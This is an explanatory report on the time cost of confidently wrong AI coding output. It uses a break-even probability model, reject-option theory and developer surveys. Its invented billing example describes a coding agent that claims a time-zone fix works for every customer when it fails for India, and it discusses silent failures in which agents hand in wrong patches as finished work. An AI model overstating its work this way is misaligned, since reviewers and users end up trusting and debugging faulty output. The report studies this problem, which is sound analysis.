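# The debugging cost of confidently wrong AI answers in software work

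## What is a confidently wrong answer, and who pays for it?

AI coding tools write, change or explain software at a developer's request. They run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and code to predict how a piece of writing is likely to continue. Much of the code they produce works, but some is faulty, and some of the faulty code gives no sign of it. It runs, looks like the work of a competent programmer, and comes with a message that the job is finished. Somebody then has to find and fix the fault, or live with it. The time this takes is the debugging cost of a confidently wrong answer. It can fall on the developer who asked, on a colleague, or on a stranger who uses the program months later.

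The cost of debugging here includes testing, because a developer has to check an answer before knowing whether it needs fixing. The *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic text the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) uses to certify testers, defines debugging more narrowly as reproducing a failure, finding the defect behind it and fixing that defect, and treats testing as a separate activity.

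### Inline completion, chat and coding agents

Inline completion suggests code in the editor while the developer types. In an example from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the developer types the opening line of a function named `add_two_numbers`, and the tool proposes the line that returns `a + b`. The developer accepts it or keeps typing. In chat, the developer describes a problem in ordinary language and gets back an explanation or a block of code. GitHub, which makes the Copilot coding assistant, classifies both as "assistive" features because a person uses them in the middle of a task.

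A coding agent takes over more of the task, reading files, editing code and running commands over many steps. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes this as a loop of planning, executing, validating and revising that ends when the agent meets a stopping condition. Agents can work without anyone watching, though GitHub says they typically need a person's approval for sensitive actions.

These uses differ greatly in how much code the developer receives at once. A completion may be one line, which the developer reads on the spot. An agent may return edits to a dozen files, and the developer has then moved "from driver to reviewer", as *Agentic Education* (2026) puts it. The paper also notes that the products are converging, as completion tools and chat editors add agent modes. A product's name is therefore a poor guide to which kind of use a study measured.

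### From an edit to a running program

Developers rarely edit the live program. They work on a separate copy of the code and test it there with small programs that give the code an input with a known right answer and compare the result. When the tests pass, the developer opens a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. It includes the developer's description, the discussion, the results of automated checks and the "diff", which shows the lines added and removed. A colleague reviews all this and approves the change or asks for corrections. According to Microsoft's *What are pull requests?*, merging usually requires at least one approving review and a pass on the required automated checks.

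Merging adds the change to the project's main version. Deployment then puts that version into production, the running system that customers use. If a deployment goes badly, the team can return to the previous version (a rollback) or rush out a small correction (a hotfix).

Any of these stages can reveal a fault, but none is guaranteed to. According to ISTQB's testing principles, testing can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence. Some defects cause a failure only in specific circumstances, which tests may not cover because nobody thought of them.

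### Wrong answers, visible failures and abstentions

A confidently wrong answer is incorrect AI output presented as correct, with no warning the developer could act on. "Confident" describes how the answer is presented and doesn't imply a state of mind. An inline suggestion can be confident without any confident wording, because its appearance as the next line of code presents it as right. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't count as a warning, because it accompanies right and wrong answers alike and doesn't show the developer where to look. A remark that the code has tests only for European dates does count, as would a stated probability of being right if it were well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the system is right.

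"Incorrect" also needs a definition. Researchers on automated program repair distinguish a plausible patch, which passes every available test, from a correct one. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the distinction matters because a plausible patch may leave the defect in place, remove required behavior, or open a security hole. In this report, a change is incorrect if it doesn't achieve what it had to for the program's users. Passing tests is evidence that it does, and often the only evidence available.

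Some AI-generated code fails visibly. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2026), by Gao, Tahir and colleagues, includes a program in which the model opened a bracket and never closed it. Python refuses to run such a file and prints an error message. The developer loses some time, but nobody mistakes the code for finished work, and the message gives a clue to the fault. Code with a logic bug, by contrast, runs normally and returns a wrong result. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) calls the equivalent in coding agents a silent semantic failure, in which nothing crashes and the run looks complete, but the well-formed patch is wrong in meaning. It also distinguishes the submit rate, the share of runs in which the agent hands in a change, from the resolve rate, the share in which the change passes the project's tests. An agent can therefore have a perfect submit rate even if every patch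 is wrong.

Abstention means declining to answer, replying "I don't know", or making no change to the code. Sometimes it is the right output, for instance when a colleague has already fixed the reported bug. Over-abstention means declining when the system could have given a correct answer or when the code needed a change. The break-even probability is the chance of being right above which answering saves time, on average, compared with abstaining. A scoring rule can reflect this tradeoff through a wrong-answer penalty, the number of points deducted for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0.

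### One bug with several endings

This example and its figures are invented. A company sells subscriptions in the United States, Europe and India. Its billing program stores the time of each payment in UTC, the world's reference time, and prints a date on the customer's monthly statement. Customers in New York complain that their evening payments carry the next day's date. A developer would need 60 minutes to fix this by hand, but instead spends 5 minutes describing the bug to a coding agent.

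The agent adds a step that shifts each stored time by the customer's UTC offset, which it records as a whole number of hours. It writes tests for New York, London and Berlin, which all pass, and reports that the bug is fixed for every customer. But Indian clocks run five and a half hours ahead of UTC, and the program shifts Indian payments by only five. A payment made at 12:10 a.m. on 1 April is therefore recorded as 11:40 p.m. on 31 March and lands on the wrong statement. Indian payments made outside the first half hour after midnight get the right date.

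Faults of this type are common. In *It's About Time*, a study of 151 date and time bugs in open-source Python projects, time-zone mistakes were the largest contributing factor. The useless tests are realistic too. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) warn in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* that generated tests can share the mistaken assumptions of the code they check. They recommend running the test for a bug fix on the old code, where it should fail. The New York test would meet this requirement, since it fails on the old code and passes on the new, but there is still no test for India.

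Suppose first that the author of the change catches the fault. The author studies the diff for 15 minutes, notices that the offsets are all whole hours, remembers the Indian customers and tries one payment. Those 15 minutes are checking time, which is time spent reading, running or testing AI output to decide whether it is right. The author then has the agent take its offsets from a standard time-zone database and adds a test for India. This takes 10 minutes of repair time, which is time spent changing AI output until it is acceptable. A reviewer later spends 20 minutes on the corrected pull request. Correct and incorrect patches look alike until they are checked, so a careful author would have spent the checking time even if the patch had been correct. The wrong answer therefore caused only part of this work.

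The repair could also fail. If each correction breaks something else, the author might give up after 20 minutes, delete the agent's code and write the fix by hand in the usual 60. The 40 minutes spent on the agent's version (5 for the request, 15 for checking and 20 for attempted repair) then become discarded work, meaning time spent on AI output that the developer ends up throwing away. The last 35 of those minutes also fit under checking and repair, so to avoid counting them twice, this example counts them only as discarded work.

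In another ending, the author skims the patch for 5 minutes, sees the tests pass and opens the pull request. The fault is now an escaped error, meaning that it has passed the author's check and a reviewer, a test or a user will have to find it. The reviewer finds it after 20 minutes and spends 10 more writing a comment with the Indian payment as a counterexample. The author has moved on to other work and needs 10 minutes to recall the details, then 15 to repair the code. The reviewer takes another 10 minutes to review the change again.

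The reviewer spends hardly any of the first 20 minutes reading the few changed lines, and most of it checking the claim that the fix works for every customer. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise separates the effort of reading a diff from the effort of establishing that its supporting claims hold. If the author supplies no reasons for the change and no evidence beyond the agent's own tests, the reviewer has to reconstruct them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) call this reviewability debt, the work that reviewers take on when a contribution arrives without rationale, validation or a responsible owner. A correct patch can also create this debt, so slow reviews of AI code don't by themselves prove that the answers were wrong.

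Finally, suppose the reviewer also misses the fault and approves the change after 20 minutes. Six weeks after deployment, a customer in India spends half an hour working out why a statement is wrong and writing to complain. A support worker spends 30 minutes on the complaint. An engineer who has never seen the change tries to reproduce the problem with a payment at noon, gets the right date, and needs two hours to find the cause and 20 minutes to fix it. A second reviewer spends 20 minutes on the correction, and a clerk spends two hours amending old statements. Much of the engineer's time goes on steps the earlier endings did not need. According to ISTQB, someone who finds a defect by reading the code has already located it and can remove it straight away, whereas a failure in a running program must first be reproduced and diagnosed.

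| Minutes spent by | Fix by hand, no AI | Author repairs the patch | Author discards the patch | Reviewer finds the fault | Customer finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 60 | 30 | 100 | 35 | 10 |
| First reviewer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Other staff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 310 |
| Customer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 50 | 120 | 75 | 370 |

These minutes are invented, so they can't show how large the real effects are, but they illustrate how work can shift from one person to another. The author spends the least time, 10 minutes, in the ending with the largest total. When the reviewer finds the fault, the total is slightly lower than for a fix by hand, but the author has saved 25 minutes and the reviewer has spent 20 more. Baltes and colleagues call this an externality, the economists' term for a cost that falls on someone other than the person who caused it. They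 also note that the same developer can submit one change and review another, so in a small team the time an author saves may be offset by later review work.

A study's method determines which of these entries it can record. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) sorts the evidence into what developers report, how they perform on controlled tasks and what they ship. A survey records what people notice and remember, including frustration and abandoned attempts, but the author in the last ending would report only a quick success. A randomized trial assigns tasks at random to be done with or without AI, so it can show whether the tool caused a difference in time, but it usually stops measuring when the author finishes. Telemetry, the usage records that editors, AI tools and code repositories log automatically, can follow a change for months. It would include the hasty approval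 and the second deployment six weeks later, but might not link them.

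## When does a wrong answer cost more than no answer?

A wrong answer usually takes more of a developer's time than an abstention, because the developer spends time on it and still has the whole task to do. But nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, and a tool that abstains more often will also withhold some right ones. Whether the tool should answer therefore depends on the break-even probability, which is the chance of being right at which answering and abstaining take the developer the same time on average.

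### Deriving the break-even probability

A simple model needs six quantities. One is a probability and the others are in minutes:

- T is the time the task takes without AI.
- v is the checking time, which is the same for right and wrong answers.
- d is the further time lost on a wrong answer before the developer drops it.
- m is the chance that a wrong answer escapes the developer's check.
- L is the total cost of an escaped error, counting everyone's time.
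- r is the time it takes to read an abstention.

The model leaves out the time spent writing the request and the time a colleague spends on routine review, because that time is spent whether or not the tool answers.

A right answer costs v minutes. A wrong answer also costs v, plus whatever follows. With probability 1 − m the developer notices the fault, loses d minutes and does the task by hand, which takes d + T. With probability m the fault escapes and costs L. The average further cost of a wrong answer, W, is therefore

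W = (1 − m)(d + T) + mL.

If p is the chance that the answer is right, an answer costs v + (1 − p)W on average, and an abstention costs r + T. Answering saves time when

v + (1 − p)W < r + T.

Subtracting v from both sides, dividing by W and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

p > 1 − (r + T − v)/W.

For a task with T = 60, v = 10, d = 20 and r = 1, an abstention takes 61 minutes and a right answer takes 10, so a right answer saves 51. If the developer catches every wrong answer (m = 0), each one takes 10 + 20 + 60 = 90 minutes, 29 more than an abstention. W is 80, and the break-even probability is 1 − 51/80, or 36%, so a tool can save time here even if it is wrong more often than it is right.

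If one wrong answer in five escapes and each escaped error wastes 240 minutes, W rises to 112 and the break-even probability to 54%. Those 240 minutes are fewer than the 340 that other staff and the customer lost to the misdated Indian payments in the earlier example. If an escaped error wastes 1,000 minutes, W is 264 and the break-even probability is 81%.

| Case | W (minutes) | Saved by a right answer | Lost by a wrong answer | Break-even probability | Equivalent wrong-answer penalty |
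|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors escape | 80 | 51 | 29 | 36% | 0.6 |
| 20% escape, L = 240 | 112 | 51 | 61 | 54% | 1.2 |
| 20% escape, L = 1,000 | 264 | 51 | 213 | 81% | 4.2 |

The savings and losses are in minutes, compared with getting no answer. Only the ratios between the times matter, so the same formula works for an inline completion that takes seconds to check and for an agent's patch that takes hours.

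### Why rare errors can dominate

In the last row of the table, the developer catches four wrong answers out of five, but the fifth accounts for 200 of the 264 minutes in W. Uncaught wrong answers still have a large effect when they are much rarer. If only 1% of wrong answers go uncaught but each takes up 10,000 minutes, about 21 eight-hour days, the break-even probability is 72%. A developer who had seen only the wrong answers that were caught would estimate it at 36%, and might use the tool for months before learning that this estimate was too low.

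Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, make a similar calculation for medical diagnosis. They assume that about one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one in 100,000 leads to a malpractice suit, and that two thirds of suits involve a real error. The chance of a suit after an error is therefore about one in 1,500. With an average payout of $500,000, each error costs about $333 on average. The estimate covers only payouts, so it omits the harm to patients who never sue.

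An escaped error is sometimes the better outcome. In the example, a caught error takes d + T, or 80 minutes, to deal with after the check. If the fault is a misaligned heading in a script that someone will run once, living with it takes less time than noticing it and starting again.

The break-even probability also depends on whose time is counted. Suppose a developer never hears about the faults that escape and so treats L as zero. With m still at 0.2, the developer's W falls to 64 and their break-even probability to 20%. The team's L is still 1,000, so its break-even probability stays at 81%. A tool that is right half the time then saves the developer an average of 19 minutes per answer, but the team loses 81.

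*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyzes this conflict for work in general. In its model, a worker chooses how often to hand a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort raises the chance of catching an error, with diminishing returns, and a failure harms the worker and the employer by different amounts. Workers who are bad at spotting errors may then do best for themselves by delegating more and checking less, even if they are neither lazy nor too trusting of AI, and this leaves the employer worse off.

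A slight difference in checking skill can also switch the worker's best choice between delegating everything and delegating nothing. For a given level of checking, the benefit rises or falls linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is either all or none. These are theorems about rational workers, and real developers may behave differently.

### The reject option and the wrong-answer penalty

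The break-even rule is much older than AI coding tools and comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as a scanner that decides which letter a mark on paper represents. A classifier with a reject option can leave a case to a person instead of deciding it. VisionBib's *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography, credits C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition with introducing rejection into classification. Chow's 1970 paper on the tradeoff between errors and rejections set out the optimum rule, which later authors call Chow's rule.

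*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates this rule. If a correct decision costs 0, an error 1 and a rejection c, the classifier should decide only if the probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. The time model reduces to the same rule. After subtracting v from all three of its costs and dividing by W, a right answer costs 0, a wrong one 1, and an abstention (r + T − v)/W, which is c.

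*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) presents a version of the rule in which the cost of rejection can vary by input. A coding tool would need that flexibility, since a 60% chance of being right may be enough for a prototype but far too low for a payment system.

The threshold also determines a wrong-answer penalty. If the penalty is k points, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)k, which beats the zero for abstaining when p exceeds k/(1 + k). To make answering pay only above a threshold t, a test should therefore set k = t/(1 − t). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this penalty and want tests to state the threshold in their instructions. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

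In the time model, the penalty is the time a wrong answer loses divided by the time a right answer saves, which is 29/51, 61/51 or 213/51 in the three cases. A test that deducts nothing for wrong answers implies a threshold of zero, so any guess is worth making.

Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The example supports their point, since the last two rows of the table have the same task, tool and checking time, but the right penalty is 1.2 in one and 4.2 in the other.

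### Where the model is too simple

A wrong answer may still contain something useful. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare AI models' work with professionals' work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Other experts then rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". If a developer can keep part of a wrong answer, d may be negative. In the example with no escaped errors, a wrong answer that saves 9 of the 60 minutes makes up for the extra time spent on checking, so answering is worthwhile however rarely the tool is right. If 20% of errors escape at 1,000 minutes each, the same saving lowers the threshold only from 81% to 79%.

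The cost model assumes that developers make no mistakes. Huang and colleagues instead include a chance that the worker fails too. Suppose one hand-written change in ten lets a fault escape, and each escaped fault takes up 1,000 minutes. This adds an average of 100 minutes to each task done by hand and lowers the threshold from 81% to 56%. A fair comparison therefore needs the escape rate for human code as well as for AI code.

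After an abstention, developers may rephrase the request and try again instead of doing the task themselves. If this wastes another 14 minutes, r rises from 1 to 15, and the thresholds in the first and last cases fall to 19% and 75%. A successful second attempt would raise the thresholds, because the developer would lose less time to the abstention.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate what happens when an expert keeps asking after an unsatisfactory answer. Their tasks take an average of 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing a model's attempt takes 109. Ignoring the model's running time, one attempt saves time on average if its chance of success exceeds 109/404, or 27%. Under their formula, allowing more attempts makes the gain or loss bigger but doesn't change this threshold, because each attempt has the same chance of success. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would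 work at 0.87 times the unaided speed with one attempt and 0.46 times with repeated attempts. For GPT-5, which won 39%, the figures are 1.12 and 1.39. Retries may work better in practice, since people learn from the failure and improve the request.

These speeds are calculated from separately measured times and, as the paper acknowledges, leave out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. Experts classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic. If only those failures escaped review, and each set work back by 30 eight-hour working days, the 27% threshold would rise to 64%.

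Good automated tests can make checking almost free. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, prices an automated check at four virtual processors and $0.05 per processor-hour, so ten minutes of testing costs about three cents. The paper states that this is not an estimate of the cost of human review. Someone also has to write the tests, and a passing result helps only to the extent that they cover the fault. If tests cut the checking time v from 10 minutes to 1 but miss the same errors as before, the threshold falls from 36% to 25% when no errors escape, but only from 81% to 77% in the worst case.

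In that case, a slower but more accurate check helps more. Doubling the checking time to 20 minutes while cutting the escape rate from 20% to 5% would lower the threshold from 81% to 67%. The extra ten minutes save more time than they take only if the tool is wrong more than about 7% of the time, so a thorough check of each answer is harder to justify for more reliable tools.

Chow's rule assumes that the probability p is known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories.

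The decision needs less precision than this suggests, however, because the tool's estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, confusing 88% with 96% doesn't change the decision to answer, but confusing 60% with 90% does. In the case with the 81% threshold, a tool that is right 90% of the time saves an average of 25 minutes per answer. If it estimates 90% but is right only 60% of the time, it still answers, and loses an average of 55 minutes per answer.

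### Do published cost models count wrong answers?

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) contains the published model closest to this one, which covers when GitHub Copilot should display an inline completion. The threshold for showing a suggestion is the time spent verifying it and waiting for it, divided by the time saved by accepting it (the time to write the code by hand minus the time to edit the suggestion). If waiting time, editing time, d, m and r are all zero, both models give the same threshold, v/T, which is 17% in the example.

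Mozannar and colleagues' formula uses the probability that the programmer accepts a suggestion, so a wrong suggestion counts as a success if the programmer accepts it. The formula has no term for the time lost to that suggestion later. Verification time was also hard to estimate. With data from 535 programmers, their best prediction explained only 13% of its variation, hardly better than guessing the median every time. Programmers also do some of their checking after they accept a suggestion. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), counting those later checks raised one average checking time from about 4 seconds to 7.

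*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of a correct solution. An attempt that costs 10 cents and succeeds one time in five has a cost-of-pass of 50 cents. This counts a wrong answer only as the cost of another attempt and leaves out the cost of checking which answers are right. If a developer whose time is worth $1 a minute spent 10 minutes checking each attempt, the expected cost would rise to $50.50.

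Zellinger and Thomson assign separate dollar prices to an error, a delay and an abstention, which is enough to reproduce Chow's rule. But the user has to supply the price of an error as a single number, so the model can't separate the cost of repair from the cost of escaped errors.

In *ACEM*, El-Ramly (2026) estimates the cost of software projects run with coding agents by adding up spending on the AI model, human oversight and computing infrastructure. Wrong output raises the total through extra AI usage for retries and through reviewers' time, calculated as the rejection rate multiplied by the hours of rework. In an invented example of a complex feature, 45% of outputs are rejected and each rejection takes three hours of a $50-an-hour reviewer's time. Rework then costs $67.50, more than the $50 spent on review or the $35 on the AI model. The formula leaves out the cost of undetected errors,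 although their possible consequences help determine how much oversight a task gets. El-Ramly has not yet calibrated the cost model on real projects.

El-Ramly also describes an effort model by Alaswad and colleagues, who studied 22 developers on 110 real tasks. They found that checking and correcting AI output affected effort more than task size did. This supports giving v and d their own terms, but it doesn't provide a value for L.

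*Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (Neves, Gama and Garcia, 2026) uses a simpler comparison. Six students built a tool that helps programmers find their way around unfamiliar code. The study compares their actual AI spending and logged hours with an estimate of what professionals would have needed without AI. The 35.2 logged hours include rework, but the comparison doesn't count it separately, and it leaves out faults that surface after the project.

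| Model | Checking | Repairing or redoing | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zellinger and Thomson | No separate term | No separate term | Within a single price of error |
| Erol and colleagues | No | Another AI attempt only | No |
| El-Ramly | Yes | Yes | Affect only the level of oversight |
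| Neves and colleagues | Within total hours | Within total hours | No |

Only Huang and colleagues model all three costs separately, but their model covers delegated work in general and has no measured values for software. The value of T is also uncertain, because nobody observes how long the same task would have taken without AI. Neves and colleagues first reported that their project had cost 19.4 times less than it would have without AI. They then found that they had priced the AI by usage, although a flat subscription covered most of it, and had priced the professionals' hours at wages from richer regions. The corrected ratio was 9.9, which still depends on the students' own estimate that professionals would have needed 329 hours.

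## What do developers say they lose?

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, developers complain widely about AI code that is nearly right, and many report extra work reviewing it. The surveys don't show how many minutes developers lose to each wrong answer, however, and people have changed the meaning of some of the best-known figures when quoting them.

### "Almost right, but not quite"

The largest survey comes from Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers. According to ADTmag (2026), it ran from 29 May to 23 June 2025 and drew 49,009 responses, mainly through Stack Overflow's own channels. One question asked which problems or frustrations people had encountered when using AI tools, and let them select all that applied. The 31,476 people who answered it chose as follows:

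| Problem or frustration | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" | 66% |
| "Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming" | 45.2% |
| Doesn't use AI tools regularly | 23.5% |
| Less confident in own problem-solving | 20% |
| Hard to understand how or why the code works | 16.3% |
| Other | 11.6% |
| No problems encountered | 4% |

These are shares of everyone who answered, including people who rarely use AI. Because respondents could tick several boxes, the share among regular users could be anywhere from 56% to 86% for "almost right" answers, and from 28% to 59% for slower debugging.

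The debugging option also has no stated baseline. Respondents might have meant slower than debugging their own code or a colleague's, while VentureBeat (2025) took it to mean more time than expected. Stack Overflow adds in its commentary that nearly right answers often lead to the slower debugging. That is plausible, but the percentages don't establish it, since anywhere from 11% to 45% of respondents could have selected both options.

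Some coverage swaps the two figures, including Stack Overflow's own announcement. Its blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that 45% of respondents are frustrated by nearly right answers and 66% spend more time fixing them. TechSpot repeated the 45%. The chart and commentary on the survey's results page both give 66% for nearly right answers, so that is the figure to use. The blog post also presents a frustration as lost time, although the survey had no option for respondents to say that they now spend more time fixing code overall.

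Of 33,244 respondents asked how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output, 3.1% chose "highly trust" and 29.6% chose "somewhat trust", for a total of 33%, while 46% distrusted it somewhat or highly. The blog post instead puts trust at 29%, down from 40% in previous years. The 29% probably counts only the "somewhat trust" group, because the blog post's figures are three or four points below the totals VentureBeat reports (43% for 2024 and 33% for 2025), and that gap is about the size of the "highly trust" group.

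Developers can be frustrated with AI and still save time overall. In the same survey, 70% of the people who rated the effects of AI agents agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on specific tasks, and 12% disagreed. Fewer agreed that agents had improved the quality of their code (38%, with 30% disagreeing). Stack Overflow also reports that 52% of developers saw a positive effect on their productivity, but it asked them only whether AI had "changed how you complete development work", so a developer whom AI had slowed down could truthfully have answered yes.

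Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which charts the survey's results over time, warns that respondents volunteer and may not represent developers worldwide. The number of professional developers behind its chart has ranged from 26,004 (in 2025) to 67,237. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest, since distrust of AI helps it present its site as a source of human-verified answers for people with AI-generated code. Its blog post makes that case and reports that about 35% of developers sometimes visit because of a problem with AI.

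The answers also describe an earlier generation of tools. In mid-2025, only 15% of professional developers in the survey used agents at work every day, so most of their complaints would have been about chat and inline completion. By August 2026, 68% of developers used agents daily, according to a JetBrains figure quoted in *The Half-Life of Knowing How*, by the software blogger paddo (2026). JetBrains sells programming tools, and its respondents may differ from Stack Overflow's, but the gap is wide enough to suggest a real change in how people work.

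### Atlassian's falling time savings

Atlassian, which sells software for planning and building other software, reported in *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) that 68% of developers said generative AI saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later, the share was 25% according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) and 26% according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Still, 87% of developers agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code more quickly.

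Inside IT reports that Atlassian blames friction elsewhere in the development process. The most common complaint, at 65%, was extra work reviewing AI-generated code. But 51% said that searching for information slowed them down, and 50% blamed meetings, and neither has much to do with whether the AI was right. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, noted that half of the developers in Atlassian's 2025 survey were already losing more than ten hours a week to non-technical problems, so such obstacles can't easily explain a fall that came afterwards.

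The two news reports also describe the friction differently. Inside IT writes that 72% agreed there was more friction than before AI, while InfoQ writes that only 28% noticed considerably less. Since the two figures add up to 100%, the 72% may include developers who noticed no change.

It is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects lost hours, because the share of developers above a cutoff can change a lot even when the hours they save barely change. If every developer had saved 10.5 hours a week in 2025 and 9.5 in 2026, the share saving at least ten would have fallen from 100% to zero. The samples also differed. Atlassian and the polling firm Wakefield Research surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in 2025, according to Atlassian's *State of Developer Experience Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 survey had just over 1,100 developers and about 400 leaders.

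Earlier results swung just as sharply. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that 38% of developers saved any time with AI in 2024, and 99% did in 2025. Better tools could explain part of that rise, but probably not all of it. Other surveys from the time were far less positive. In one from March 2025, reported by LeadDev, only 6% of 617 engineering leaders saw a significant boost to productivity. The leaders were judging their teams' output and the developers their own hours, so both could be right if the saved time went into other work.

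According to InfoQ, engineering leaders in the 2026 survey reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. This would happen if authors passed unchecked code to the people who approve it, as in the billing example, where the reviewer spent more time and the author less. But leaders might instead be using AI more for their own work. "Managing" could also cover choosing tools and setting rules, which would take time even if every answer were correct. The finding is a reason to ask managers as well as developers how much time they spend fixing wrong AI answers, but it doesn't separate that time from the rest.

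### Who pays for the surveys

Atlassian has a stake in these results because it sells Rovo Dev, an AI tool for coding and code review. *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* uses the survey to argue for AI at every stage of software development, and the finding that AI has sped up coding while the surrounding work remains slow fits that argument. The fall from 68% to about 25% is less obviously useful for selling AI tools, which makes it somewhat more believable that developers became less enthusiastic.

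Other sellers benefit more directly from doubt about whether AI makes developers faster. GitKraken, which sells tools for managing code changes, promotes its *State of AI* (2026) with the line "Everyone feels faster. Almost nobody can prove it." It also sells a product called GitKraken Insights to engineering leaders, and leaders who want that proof are its natural customers. The line may still be true, but a slogan from a company that stands to gain from it is weak evidence.

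The wording of a survey result can matter as much as who sponsored the survey. In 2026 figures quoted by paddo, 96% of developers don't trust what AI writes and 48% check it. A year earlier, 46% of Stack Overflow's respondents distrusted AI, but 97% chose something other than "highly trust". The share not trusting AI in that survey is 46% or 97% depending on whether people with moderate or neutral views are included, so the gap between 46% and 96% doesn't necessarily show a collapse in confidence.

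### Less time writing, more time reviewing

Academic surveys are much smaller, but their questions relate more closely to the costs in the model. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first round had 158 eligible respondents and the second had 101; 95 people took part in both. Participants lived in 28 countries, though 41% of the first group were in New Zealand.

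The researchers asked people whether they felt they spent more or less time on six tasks when using an assistant. They answered on a scale from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning about the same. Writing code averaged 2.10 in the first round and 1.93 in the second, when 82% reported spending less time on it and 2% reported spending more. Reviewing code was the only task with an average above 3, at 3.03 in the first round and 3.15 in the second.

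The average rating for debugging stayed slightly below 3, so these engineers felt that it took a little less of their time than before. This may not conflict with Stack Overflow's survey, in which 45% found AI-generated code slower to debug, because the questions differ. A fault in AI code may take longer to find than a fault in one's own, while AI explanations of error messages shorten the search for other faults. Several of Vella and Blincoe's participants described using AI to explain error messages.

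Among the 88 people with comparable task ratings in both rounds, 40% moved their rating for reviewing upward and 23% moved it downward. None of the changes in individual tasks was statistically significant, but a combined measure moved significantly toward checking. Vella and Blincoe subtracted the average rating for designing, writing and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) from the average for reviewing, testing and debugging, and the difference rose from 0.26 to 0.53. By the second round, 82% of the people who took part in both were using a different combination of tools, so the shift may reflect new products as much as growing experience.

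Vella and Blincoe propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. In this report's terms, that covers writing the request, checking time and repair time. Their list of six tasks did not include directing AI, so an engineer could report spending less time on nearly every listed task and still have saved little overall, if the hours went into writing prompts.

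One participant, an engineer, wrote that AI tools are often wrong but that a nearly right answer can still show a developer what to look up next. In the cost model, such an answer makes d, the further time lost on a wrong answer, small or even negative. Stack Overflow's 66% would include these useful answers as well as ones that wasted hours.

### Code that passed the developer's check

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh and asked them directly about escaped errors. They recruited respondents through professional networks and public Facebook groups for software engineers. About 77% were software engineers and 11% were students, and 80% used AI assistants several times a day.

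All but one of the 116 developers had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 78.5% had done so more than once or twice. About 71% had received code that was syntactically valid but logically wrong, and 76% had received outdated answers that the AI presented confidently. This last item comes closest to this report's definition of a confidently wrong answer, because it covers the presentation as well as the mistake.

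Only 25% of the developers thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it. Another 45% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. The most common check, used by 73%, was to run the code and look at the output. Only 27% used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, and 21% relied on review by a colleague. Running the code and looking at the output can easily miss a fault that appears only in particular circumstances. In the billing example, the agent's patch would have produced correct dates for almost every payment.

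Developers who said they read code more carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs (a correlation of −0.53, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Those who said they accepted code because it looked right reported more bugs (0.66). Careful reading probably does catch faults, but Latif and colleagues treat these links as exploratory because the same people supplied both answers. Someone willing to admit to skimming may also be more willing to admit to bugs, and that alone would produce some correlation.

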